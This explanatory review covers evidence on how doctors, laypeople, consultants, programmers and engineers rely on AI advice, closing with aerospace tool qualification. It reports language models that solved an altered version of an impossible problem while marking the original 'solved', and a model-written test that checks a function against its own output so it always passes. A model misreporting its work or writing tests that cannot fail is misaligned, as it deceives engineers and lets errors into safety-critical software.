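Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign sources, so the trial can't show that apparent support made doctors change their minds. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A doctor who was already unsure of her own answer, or found CORA's more convincing, may have read the passages more generously but would have switched regardless of them. The trial also had no group that saw answers without sources, and none that reconsidered each question without seeing CORA's answer. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from a second look.

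Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment, which would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only cover the same subject, passages that contradict the answer, or no passages at all. The experiment mentioned earlier from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this. The researchers gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no trivia questions and randomly varied whether the AI's answer came with links, an explanation, both or neither. When the AI was wrong, people agreed with it 78 percent of the time if they saw only the answer, 68 percent if they also saw links, and 77 percent if they saw both links and an explanation. Links alone also raised agreement with right answers, from 67 to 73 percent.

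Sources made laypeople in the trivia experiment more discerning, which is compatible with the dermatology result. Most of the links led to accurate pages, which often contradicted a wrong answer. The worrying cases in dermatology were those in which doctors thought a passage supported a wrong answer. Sources could help on average and still mislead in those cases. The laypeople opened a source only about a quarter of the time, while Chanda and colleagues required every doctor to rate every passage. Doctors in an ordinary clinic may read less carefully than those in the trial did.

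CORA used Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. It answered about 86 percent of the pool of questions correctly, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5 with the same retrieval system. A better model would give doctors fewer wrong answers, but we can't tell from the trial how well supported the remaining errors would look. Llama 4 Scout with retrieval was right on only 62 percent of the open-ended case reports, which gave no list of possible answers. Doctors don't get such a list in practice either, so the trial's multiple-choice questions tested the model under fairly easy conditions.

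Doctors at every level of experience improved by similar amounts, but a study of 46 doctors could easily miss moderate differences. Chanda and colleagues do not break down RAIR and RSR by experience, so it is unclear whether senior dermatologists were better at resisting wrong answers. A separate experiment on melanoma, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that adding explanations to an AI's diagnoses raised dermatologists' accuracy from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. According to the 2024 version of the study, the change was unrelated to their experience.

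### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

An AI can also show how it reached an answer, which gives an expert something to check even without a source. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats on 101 US radiologists in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis rather than choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw output from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which is now far out of date. The model gave each group either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

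In the table, a radiologist "followed" the AI if both gave the same diagnosis. When the AI gave a list, its first diagnosis counted. The ranges cover cases where the explanation itself was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
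| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance (interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find the AI's mistakes. The results fit that conclusion when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with a single diagnosis, because radiologists then followed wrong advice about equally often with and without the reasoning. They may have done better with the reasoning mainly because they followed right advice more often and because the AI was right more often.

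The AI's accuracy differed across the three formats, which makes them hard to compare, so Spitzer and colleagues tried two corrections. When they used a statistical model to adjust for whether the AI was right, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. They also compared the formats on only those cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists scored 94 percent with the reasoning, 96 percent with the list and 90 percent with a single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. This second comparison leaves out cases where the format changed the AI's answer, and it may be too small to detect a modest effect.

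The list's poor results are surprising, because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a doctor stops thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. That could explain the four of the 20 cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the list, but not three others where it was second and the radiologists still tended to choose the wrong diagnosis at the top. The experiment also did not record what each radiologist thought before seeing the AI's answer, so some who "followed" a wrong diagnosis may have reached it on their own. Without those initial diagnoses, RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for comparison with the dermatologists.

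Experience again made little difference, as radiologists with more and fewer than 12 years in the field showed broadly the same pattern. Specialists working on cases in their own field still gained 13 points from step-by-step reasoning. As in the dermatology trial, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

### Explanations for people who cannot check them

A written explanation helps someone check an AI's answer only if they can compare it with something else. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with help from an AI that was right about ten of them. When the AI gave only its verdict and its confidence, the participants' accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on the photographs it got right and fell by 14.6 on those it got wrong. When a language model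 (GPT-4V) added a written explanation, the rise was 13.4 points and the fall was 21.1.

In one case, the AI mistook an abnormal but harmless mole for a melanoma. The explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a recognised warning sign. A layperson could see some asymmetry in the photograph and feel that he had checked the answer, but he had no way of knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, or how much asymmetry should worry him.

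The same researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph, and found that wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that doctors check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI. They saw roughly 380 wrong suggestions, so at that rate wrong advice could have turned only about 44 right answers into wrong ones.

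The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. But when the doctors saw the AI's written explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points.

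## Whether novices or experts gain more from AI help

The laypeople and doctors in those dermatology experiments did different tasks, so the results can't show which group gained more from AI help. There is a good case for either group.

Novices can gain more from AI help than experts because the AI can supply knowledge that experts mostly already have. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found this pattern among 5,172 customer support agents. In 2020 and 2021, a software company gave its agents a tool, built on an early GPT model, that suggested replies during customer chats. With the tool, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled gained about 30 percent, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and their work quality fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool's suggestions spread the best agents'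 practices to the rest.

Experts might gain more from AI help because, when answers are easy to get, the scarce skill is choosing between them. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) gave small-business owners in Kenya an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could consult over WhatsApp. The adviser had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15 percent better with it, and those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8 percent worse.

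### A formula for the gain

Both patterns can follow from the same arithmetic. Let b be the share of questions a user gets right alone, and let p again be the tool's accuracy. If the user's errors and the tool's are independent, the user is wrong and the tool right on a fraction p(1 − b) of the questions, and the user corrects a share of these equal to the RAIR. The user is right and the tool wrong on a fraction (1 − p)b, and spoils a share equal to 1 − RSR. If the user keeps every answer that the tool agrees with, the change in accuracy is

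p(1 − b) × RAIR − (1 − p)b × (1 − RSR)

Suppose a novice is right 40 percent of the time alone and has a RAIR of 90 percent and an RSR of 20 percent. Suppose also that an expert is right 90 percent of the time alone and has a RAIR of 60 percent and an RSR of 90 percent.

| User | Alone | With a tool that is right 60% of the time | With a tool that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% | 60% | 85% |
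| Expert | 90% | 90% | 94.5% |

With the 60 percent tool, the novice gains almost 20 points, while the expert gains nothing because she spoils as many answers as she corrects. But the novice is still much less safe to act alone. Under the earlier threshold rule, he should act on his answer only if the harm from a mistake would be less than about 1.5 times the benefit of success, while the expert can act if the harm would be up to nine times the benefit.

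The same formula can be written as

(1 − RSR)(p − b) + p(1 − b)(RAIR + RSR − 1)

The term with (p − b) is what users would gain if they switched equally often whether the tool was right or wrong. It is positive for anyone less accurate than the tool. The other term is what users gain through judgement, by switching more often when the tool is right than when it is wrong. Of the novice's 19.6 points, 16 come from the tool being more accurate than he is and 3.6 from judgement. The expert gains 3 points through judgement and loses 3 because she sometimes follows a tool that is less accurate than she is. So the argument that novices gain more is strongest when the tool is far more accurate than they are, and the argument that experts gain more is strongest when users who can't judge the answers would be misled.

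Whether novices or experts appear to gain more also depends on how a study measures the gain. The most a user can gain is p(1 − b), which with the 60 percent tool is 36 points for the novice and 6 for the expert, so a comparison in percentage points tends to favour novices. Measuring the share of a user's errors that the tool removes can favour experts instead. An improvement from 40 to 60 percent removes a third of a user's errors, while an improvement from 90 to 95 percent removes half.

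Independence is only an approximation, but it worked fairly well for the dermatologists who used CORA. The formula predicts a gain of 13.3 points, based on their accuracy, CORA's accuracy and the two reliance measures. The actual net gain from cases where doctor and AI disagreed was 12.6 points. The prediction is too high because doctors and CORA tended to fail on the same questions, which left fewer errors that one could correct for the other.

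### Rare diseases

The difference between novices and experts should be large for rare diseases, because a specialist may know a disease that a general doctor has never seen. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 doctors at a large Chinese hospital. Seven had just finished residency, seven were attending physicians in other fields, and 14 were blood specialists at two levels of seniority. Each doctor diagnosed five real cases from admission records, first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading its reasoning.

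The specialists did significantly better than the others at first. After everyone had seen the list, the groups no longer differed significantly. The less experienced doctors had improved significantly and the specialists had not. Reading the model's reasoning added no significant further improvement.

These results fit the view that AI helps the less skilled most, but each group made only 35 diagnoses. One group's gain was significant and the other's was not, but this doesn't show that the gains differed. The lack of a significant difference between the groups after the list doesn't mean that they had become equal. The specialists also had less room to improve.

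When the list left out the right disease, doctors rarely improved. Yu and colleagues call such a list biased and conclude that it can mislead. But they counted a doctor as improving only if she reached the right diagnosis. A doctor who missed the diagnosis on her own and then got a list without it would probably not have improved even if she had ignored the list. The main statistic also groups doctors whose answers got worse with those whose answers stayed the same, so it can't show how often a bad list did harm.

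The study also gives more reason to doubt that models and doctors make independent errors. In a separate test on 158 records, the models tended to do better on the cases that the hospital's own doctors had diagnosed well on admission (a correlation of 0.57 for the top-ten lists). When a model and its user make the same errors, users with good judgement lose the most, because they would have made the best use of a disagreement.

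Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported a larger comparison in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, using a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. They gave 42 orthopaedic doctors 40 short written cases, each describing a different rare disease. The doctors diagnosed every case alone, then again on the same day after seeing the model's suggestions. The model's first choice was right in 36 of the 40 cases.

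| | 27 intermediate doctors | 15 senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 42.2% | 58.7% |
| Right after seeing the AI's suggestions | 68.8% | 83.3% |
| Gain | 26.6 points | 24.7 points |
| Share of their own errors corrected | 46% (287 of 624) | 60% (148 of 248) |

The intermediate doctors gained slightly more in percentage points, but the senior doctors gained more as a share of their own errors. The test of whether the benefit depended on seniority was inconclusive (P = 0.10), and Li and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as evidence that the two groups benefited equally.

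The counts weakly suggest that the senior doctors were better than the intermediate ones at recognising a right answer they hadn't thought of themselves. If doctors corrected themselves only where the model's first choice was right, the RAIR was between 46 and 56 percent for the intermediate doctors and between 60 and 79 percent for the senior ones. The exact values depend on how often each group had missed the four cases that the model also got wrong. With 42 doctors and one set of cases, the difference could be partly chance.

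No doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one in the 1,680 pairs of answers, whereas the dermatologists using CORA did so in 23 of 736. But the model's first choice was wrong in only four cases, and if the doctors had also got those wrong at first, they had no right answers to give up. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether seniority protects against bad advice. As in the trial of CORA, some of the improvement may also have come from considering each case a second time.

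### Seniority and wrong suggestions

An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested the effect of bad advice directly. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both graded about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent among the inexperienced and 45.5 percent among the very experienced. If the experiment had included only correct suggestions, the AI would have seemed to make inexperienced radiologists as accurate as very experienced ones.

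Seniority reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, much as training didn't prevent it in the planted-error trials in Pakistan. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it can't show how often a real system errs or what its errors look like. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats simulated reading experiments like this one as suggesting a hypothesis, not demonstrating an effect.

### A tool that checks the clinician

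In these experiments, the AI proposed an answer and the doctor judged it. At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, the AI checks the clinician's work instead. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. While the officer types up the visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but can keep the original decision.

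NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it on any other day. She may not have known enough to suspect the defect, but she knew enough to do the check the tool suggested. For a less specialised clinician, doing a suggested check is much easier than judging a finished diagnosis.

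Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to half its officers, in effect at random. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without.

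The error rate near one half is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Having the tool was not enough by itself. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could have been chance. Officers who saw red warnings left them unresolved about as often as colleagues whose warnings the system recorded but did not show. Penda also had to make the tool faster, because the advice sometimes arrived after the officer had moved on. Managers then coached officers and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20 percent, compared with 40 percent in the group that could not see the warnings.

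*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the interval around that estimate ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so a small benefit could easily have gone undetected.

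The records did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Better decisions may not measurably change patients' outcomes after two weeks when most recover anyway.

The experts also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed only 20 percent of the warnings, partly followed 57 percent and ignored 23 percent. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of these involved a warning that the experts had not rated as good, so in at least 634 the officer handled good advice badly. This is the opposite of the worry that less trained clinicians will defer to AI. Like the Oxford participants, the officers benefited less from the AI than they could have.

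Agweyu and colleagues did not test whether the benefit differed between more and less experienced officers. The Penda result is therefore evidence that clinicians with moderate training can gain from AI help, but not that they gain more than senior doctors would.

### Differences between tasks

Much of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in their tasks, including whether the task is within the model's competence. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants tasks to do with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, using it improved the quality of work by 43 percent for consultants who had started below average and by 17 percent for those who had started above average. The researchers also designed a business problem in which the figures led to the wrong answer unless the reader noticed details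 in some interview notes. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with AI. In the formula, the consultants' b was well above the model's p on this problem, so following the model lowered their accuracy.

Novices do not always gain from AI help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

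Differences in feedback may explain why AI helped weaker support agents but harmed weaker entrepreneurs. An agent who sends a bad reply usually hears from the customer within minutes. A shop owner who follows bad advice about prices may see sales fall months later and still not know why. But the two groups differed in many other ways. An early version of the entrepreneur study suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems, which would put more of their questions beyond the model's competence.

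Whether a study measures speed or correctness can also change who seems to benefit. In the earlier example, an expert who needed 60 minutes to do a task by hand lost time with a tool that was right 60 percent of the time if each check took 40 minutes. A newcomer who needs 180 minutes by hand, but can check just as well in the same 40 minutes, averages 112 minutes with the tool and saves more than an hour. A study that measured only speed would therefore show the newcomer benefiting more, even if his work contained more errors.

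*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence of experts losing time with AI. The researchers gave 16 programmers a total of 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and took 19 percent longer. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent.

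These programmers knew their projects very well, so they could work quickly by hand, and they had to meet high standards, so they had a lot to check in the AI's code. Becker and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which AI users finished a basic web server 56 percent faster. That task required no knowledge of an existing project and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data.

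The slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten took an estimated 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

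These figures probably understate the benefit, because between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Others declined to take part at all. METR thinks AI probably speeds up these programmers more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Both studies recruited experienced people, so neither shows whether a beginner would have gained more.

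The table compares the main studies by how users could notice a bad answer and what the researchers measured.

| Study and AI | How users could notice a bad answer | Measure | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents, early GPT model | Customers replied quickly | Mainly speed | Mostly the least skilled |
| Entrepreneurs, GPT-4 | Business results came late and had many causes | Business performance | Those already doing well; the others lost |
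| Consultants on suitable tasks, GPT-4 | By reading the draft | Quality | Mostly those below average |
| Consultants on the unsuitable task, GPT-4 | By comparing figures with interview notes | Correctness | Nobody on average |
| Rare blood diseases, ChatGPT-o1 | From their own knowledge and the patient's record | Correctness | Less experienced doctors |
| Rare orthopaedic diseases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | From their own knowledge and a short description | Correctness | Both groups |
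| Experienced programmers, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | By testing and reviewing code | Speed | Nobody on average |

Less skilled users did best where the model was well suited to the task, or at least knew more than they did. In the two cases where AI made some people's results worse, bad advice was hard to recognise. This fits the formula, but the seven results differ in too many respects to tell which difference mattered most. All the models in the table are older than the best ones now available. As models improve, p rises above b for more users and more tasks, so more of today's experts will gain the way novices do.

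### Whether AI use weakens the skills that checking needs

An expert can check an AI's answers because she learned to do the work without it. If she stops practising without AI, her own accuracy may fall, making her less able to resist a wrong answer.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI. After AI had become routine, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, a relative fall of about a fifth.

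The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The tool was also an image-recognition system, not a language model. Still, the possible loss is large enough to matter. In a randomised trial that the same review describes, using AI raised doctors' detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If both results are right, patients benefit when the AI is on but may be worse off than before its introduction when it is off.

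At Penda, the officers seem to have learned from the tool. Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which the first warning in some part of the visit was red, before the officer could respond. Over the study, this share fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers with the tool, while it stayed between 45 and 50 percent among the others. The officers may have become better clinicians, but they may also have learned what to write in their notes to avoid a warning, since a missing entry, such as a vital sign, could trigger one. The surest way to tell would be to switch off the tool and have physicians observe the visits.

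The support agents' tool sometimes failed, which provided that kind of test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had used the tool for some time kept part of their improvement during outages. Suggested replies may teach well because an agent sees a good example and the customer's response to it many times a day.

Students who use AI to complete their work don't necessarily learn to do it alone. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports that a review of 72 studies found reliable short-term gains in efficiency but weak transfer to independent skill. Another analysis pooled studies of science and engineering students and found a positive average effect on learning, though the effect varied enormously between studies. It disappeared after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish favourable results.

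Mahmoud also describes a study of beginners in programming. Stronger students ignored the AI's poor suggestions and used the rest to work faster. Struggling students followed the poor suggestions and went further wrong, and some overestimated how much they understood. The Kenyan entrepreneurs showed the same pattern, but it is more serious in education because the students who can't yet judge the answers are the ones who need to learn how.

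There is less evidence on working professionals. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 people who work in software. Many said they turned to a language model before documentation or colleagues, though they also said they still checked its output. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test skills. The programmers studied by Becker and colleagues misjudged whether AI had made them faster, so people may also fail to notice a gradual loss of skill.

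An employer might not notice from results that an expert's skills have declined. Suppose the expert from the earlier example uses a tool that is right 95 percent of the time. At first, she is right 90 percent of the time alone and about 95 percent with the tool. After some years, her own accuracy has fallen to 80 percent, her RSR has fallen from 90 to 70 percent, and her RAIR has risen from 60 to 80 percent because she defers more. With the tool, she is still right 94 percent of the time. Her employer would see a drop of about one point, although she now makes twice as many errors without the tool and is three times as likely to give up a right answer when the tool is wrong.

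## Aerospace engineering: check the output or qualify the tool

Aviation regulators set rules for checking tools rather than leaving it to each expert's judgment. A company that writes flight software must either verify a tool's output or formally demonstrate that it can rely on the tool without checking each output, which is called tool qualification. The rule predates chatbots but also applies to them, and it matters more the more often they are wrong.

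### How well models answer aerospace questions

An engineering assistant has to recognise the questions it can't answer. Silva, Marsh and colleagues built a test called AeroEngQA partly to measure this, and describe it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and In-Context Prompted Large Language Models in Aircraft Engineering*. Four engineers wrote 80 questions, each with one or two passages from a public document such as a NASA report, an accident report or a patent. For half the questions, the passages did not contain the answer, and the right response was to say so.

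The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier) often answered anyway, with wrong answers that resembled the passage. Showing them a few examples beforehand raised accuracy by about 5 to 10 percent. Sometimes a model gave a sensible answer to an "unanswerable" question, apparently from its training, but that is still a problem for an engineer who has to trace every figure to a document.

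*APBench and benchmarking large language model performance in fundamental astrodynamics problems* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the mechanics of spaceflight. *Taramandal-GPT* (Sharma, Gupta and Abidi, 2026) reports how some older models that anyone can download did on APBench's 299 questions. The best, Qwen2.5-Math 72B from 2024, got 52 percent right, and Llama 3.1 70B got 32 percent. The marking was generous, since 5.6 would count as correct if the true value were 5.2. An orbital speed 7 percent too low would probably pass, but a spacecraft moving that slowly 400 kilometres up would fall back into the atmosphere.

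In January 2025, Coder, Coder and Maughmer tested ChatGPT-4 and Google's Gemini at Penn State on 100 multiple-choice questions from their own aerodynamics and aeronautics exams. ChatGPT-4 got 69 percent right and Gemini 63 percent, and accuracy fell as questions demanded more reasoning (*Aerospace Engineering Education in the Era of Generative AI*, 2025).

| What the question required | Questions | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini |
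|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a fact | 37 | 86.5% | 75.7% |
| Understanding a concept | 42 | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Applying knowledge to a new situation | 18 | 50% | 50% |
| Analysing how ideas relate | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The last row is weak evidence because it covers only three questions. A model that could answer half of such questions would still miss all three one time in eight. The decline across the other rows is better supported.

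Some of the wrong answers were plausible. One question was about downwash, the downward flow of air that a wing creates, when every part of the wing carries the same load. Gemini answered that the downwash is constant along the wing. That is true in a better-known case, where the load tapers towards the tips in the shape of an ellipse. With an even load, the downwash is greatest at the tips. A student who half remembered the textbook might well have accepted Gemini's answer.

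Newer models do far better on problems like these. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models that autumn. Four, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved all 52 standard mechanics problems. GPT-6 Astra also solved all 25 harder ones in each of three runs.

Yang and Wang then took 30 valid problems and made each impossible by changing one fact. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 millimetres, but in the altered problem a gauge shows the end 2.84 millimetres lower. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models (Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 combined replies. In 11 of those 12, the model mentioned the flaw, solved a corrected problem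 and reported the original as "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply could see that the model had changed the problem, but a program that read only the status would pass the numbers on.

Progress has been slower on the details of aviation rules. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) reports results for 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about regulations and airport ground operations. The best score rose from about 75 percent in early 2025 to 82.7 percent, from GPT-5.5, by June 2026. Aviation professionals scored around 95 percent, but only a few took the quiz, at a conference. Models did worst on US regulations, where they got an average of 53 percent of questions wrong, though some answers were marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

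A company can't always use the strongest model, because it may have to keep confidential designs on its own computers. One model that Brooker and Hughes ran locally scored 77.3 percent, so the loss in performance can be modest. But *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), a test across nine engineering fields, reports that performance dropped steeply for very small models and describes them as unsuitable for safety-critical work.

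### The rule for software tools

The standard DO-178C sets out how to develop and verify software for aircraft, and its companion DO-330 how to qualify the tools used in that work. Both date from 2011. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts them in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its guidance on aircraft software. A company may propose another method if it is equally safe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a closely matching document, so the same test applies in the US.

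Under DO-178C, a company has to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process, unless someone verifies the tool's output as the standard already requires.

How demanding the qualification is depends on what the tool could do wrong, for which DO-178C has three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the flight software, so the tool could put an error into it. A program that turns a design into code is an example.
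2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the company also uses the result to justify cutting some other check or development step.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the company doesn't use its results to cut anything else.

A tool that only checks software is less dangerous than one that writes it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a verification tool does not introduce errors, though it may miss them.

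How strictly the tool must be qualified also depends on how much harm the flight software could do. Together, these factors determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Worst effect if the flight software fails | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
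| Catastrophic (Level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (Level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (Level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (Level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The tool's accuracy is not a factor in the table. A company can use a tool that is right 60 percent of the time without qualifying it, provided that engineers catch the errors, but a tool that is right 99 percent of the time still needs qualification if nobody checks its output.

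### A model that drafts tests for flight software

Suppose a function in the flight software converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The requirement is to subtract 500 from the reading to get the temperature in tenths of a degree, so a reading of 1,000 means 50.0°C. The programmer mistakenly subtracted 50, so the function returns 95.0°C. An engineer asks a language model to write a test.

*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) shows how a test like this can go wrong. In its example, the model's test gets the "correct" temperature by calling the function it is supposed to test. Here, such a test would compare 95.0 with 95.0 and pass, and it would pass whatever value the function returned. It would also run every line of the function, so a tool that measures how much of the code the tests run would find nothing missing.

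If the company chooses to check the output, an engineer compares each test with the requirement. She works out that the answer should be 50.0°C, sees that this number appears nowhere in the test, and rewrites the test. The new test fails and exposes the programmer's mistake. Because the company's evidence is about the tests, it needs none about the model and can switch to a newer one the next day.

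If the company wants to skip that review, it has to qualify the model. A tool that drafts tests could miss an error but can't insert one into the flight software, so it would need TQL-5. If the company also used the tests to justify skipping a separate inspection of the code, the requirement would rise to TQL-4 for the two most critical kinds of software. If the model wrote the temperature function and nobody verified the code, it would need TQL-1 for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

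### Why a general language model is hard to qualify

Seres considers qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". He works for a company that sells AI-assisted checking for this kind of software, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative, but there are good reasons to agree with him.

The company would first have to write down what the tool does. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches other software for errors, lists what DO-330 would require. The list includes a statement of the tool's intended behaviour and limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and controls to ensure developers use the qualified version. This is manageable for a program with a narrow purpose, but a chatbot accepts any text and can reply in countless ways, and nobody can verify a requirement like "writes good tests".

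The model would also have to behave consistently, and Yang and Wang found large variation between tests. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs. In a later retest with the same prompts and model name, it rejected 12. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its results normally varied that much. A company that had qualified the model on the earlier runs would not be able to tell either.

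Small changes in the instructions can matter as much. When Yang and Wang let the models report a problem as "flawed" and asked them to name the defect, Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. But three of the four models compared then solved fewer of the valid problems. Any qualification would therefore have to cover the exact instructions and reply format as well as the model.

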